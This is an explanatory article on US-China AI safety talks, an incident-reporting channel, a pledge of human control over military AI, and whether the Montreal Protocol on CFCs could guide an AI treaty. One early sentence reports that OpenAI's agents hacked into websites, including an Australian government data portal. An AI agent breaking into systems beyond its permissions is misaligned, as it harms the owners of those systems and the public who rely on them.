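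In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such a channel could have helped after OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. India failed to call Pakistan with such an explanation after its missile landed there.

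The investor Stephen Wu told reporters that the channel's value would depend on how the two governments defined an incident and who would answer. An explanation would also help only if the other side believed it, and a government that had ordered an attack could falsely blame a runaway agent.

After the Shenzhen summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Neither country can check such a promise by looking at the other's weapons, because either a person or a program can control the same missile. At the summit, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation"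 of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, thought an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### Could governments treat AI like CFCs?

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful example of countries giving up a dangerous technology together. AI shares only some of the conditions that made this easier.

| Condition | CFCs | AI |
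|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Instruments recorded the loss of ozone | Researchers can test abilities and count incidents, but have no agreed measure of lost control |
| Few producers | A few companies made most of the supply | A few companies build the most capable systems, but people can copy and share finished models |
| Substitutes | Industry found other chemicals for most uses | Simpler software can replace AI in some uses, but nothing replaces its general abilities |
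| Detecting cheats | Air samples revealed illegal production | Large data centres are visible, but what they are computing is not |
| Military value | Almost none | Governments expect a large advantage |

Controlling AI most resembles controlling CFCs at the start of the supply chain. Training the most capable AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few factories can make. Governments could track these chips and block their sale to countries outside an agreement, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with non-members. These controls would work less well if developers learned to train dangerous systems with far fewer chips.

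An AI treaty could also start weak, as the Montreal Protocol did. It could begin with shared tests and incident reports, then add limits as evidence arrived. DuPont's change of position shows that companies may support rules that also bind their competitors.

The ozone layer thinned slowly enough for governments to strengthen a weak first treaty. A gradual loss of human control over AI might allow similar corrections, but a sudden one might not. A country that secretly made CFCs gained only a little money, whereas one that secretly built a much more capable AI system might gain power over its rivals, as it might with nuclear weapons.

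The Montreal Protocol is therefore more useful as a guide to designing a treaty than as evidence that governments will agree to one. Its trade rules and adjustable limits could work for AI if the main powers wanted an agreement. They wanted one for CFCs because there was a visible hole in the ozone layer and a cheap way to stop making it worse. So far, AI has caused no such visible damage, and governments have no cheap way to reduce its dangers.
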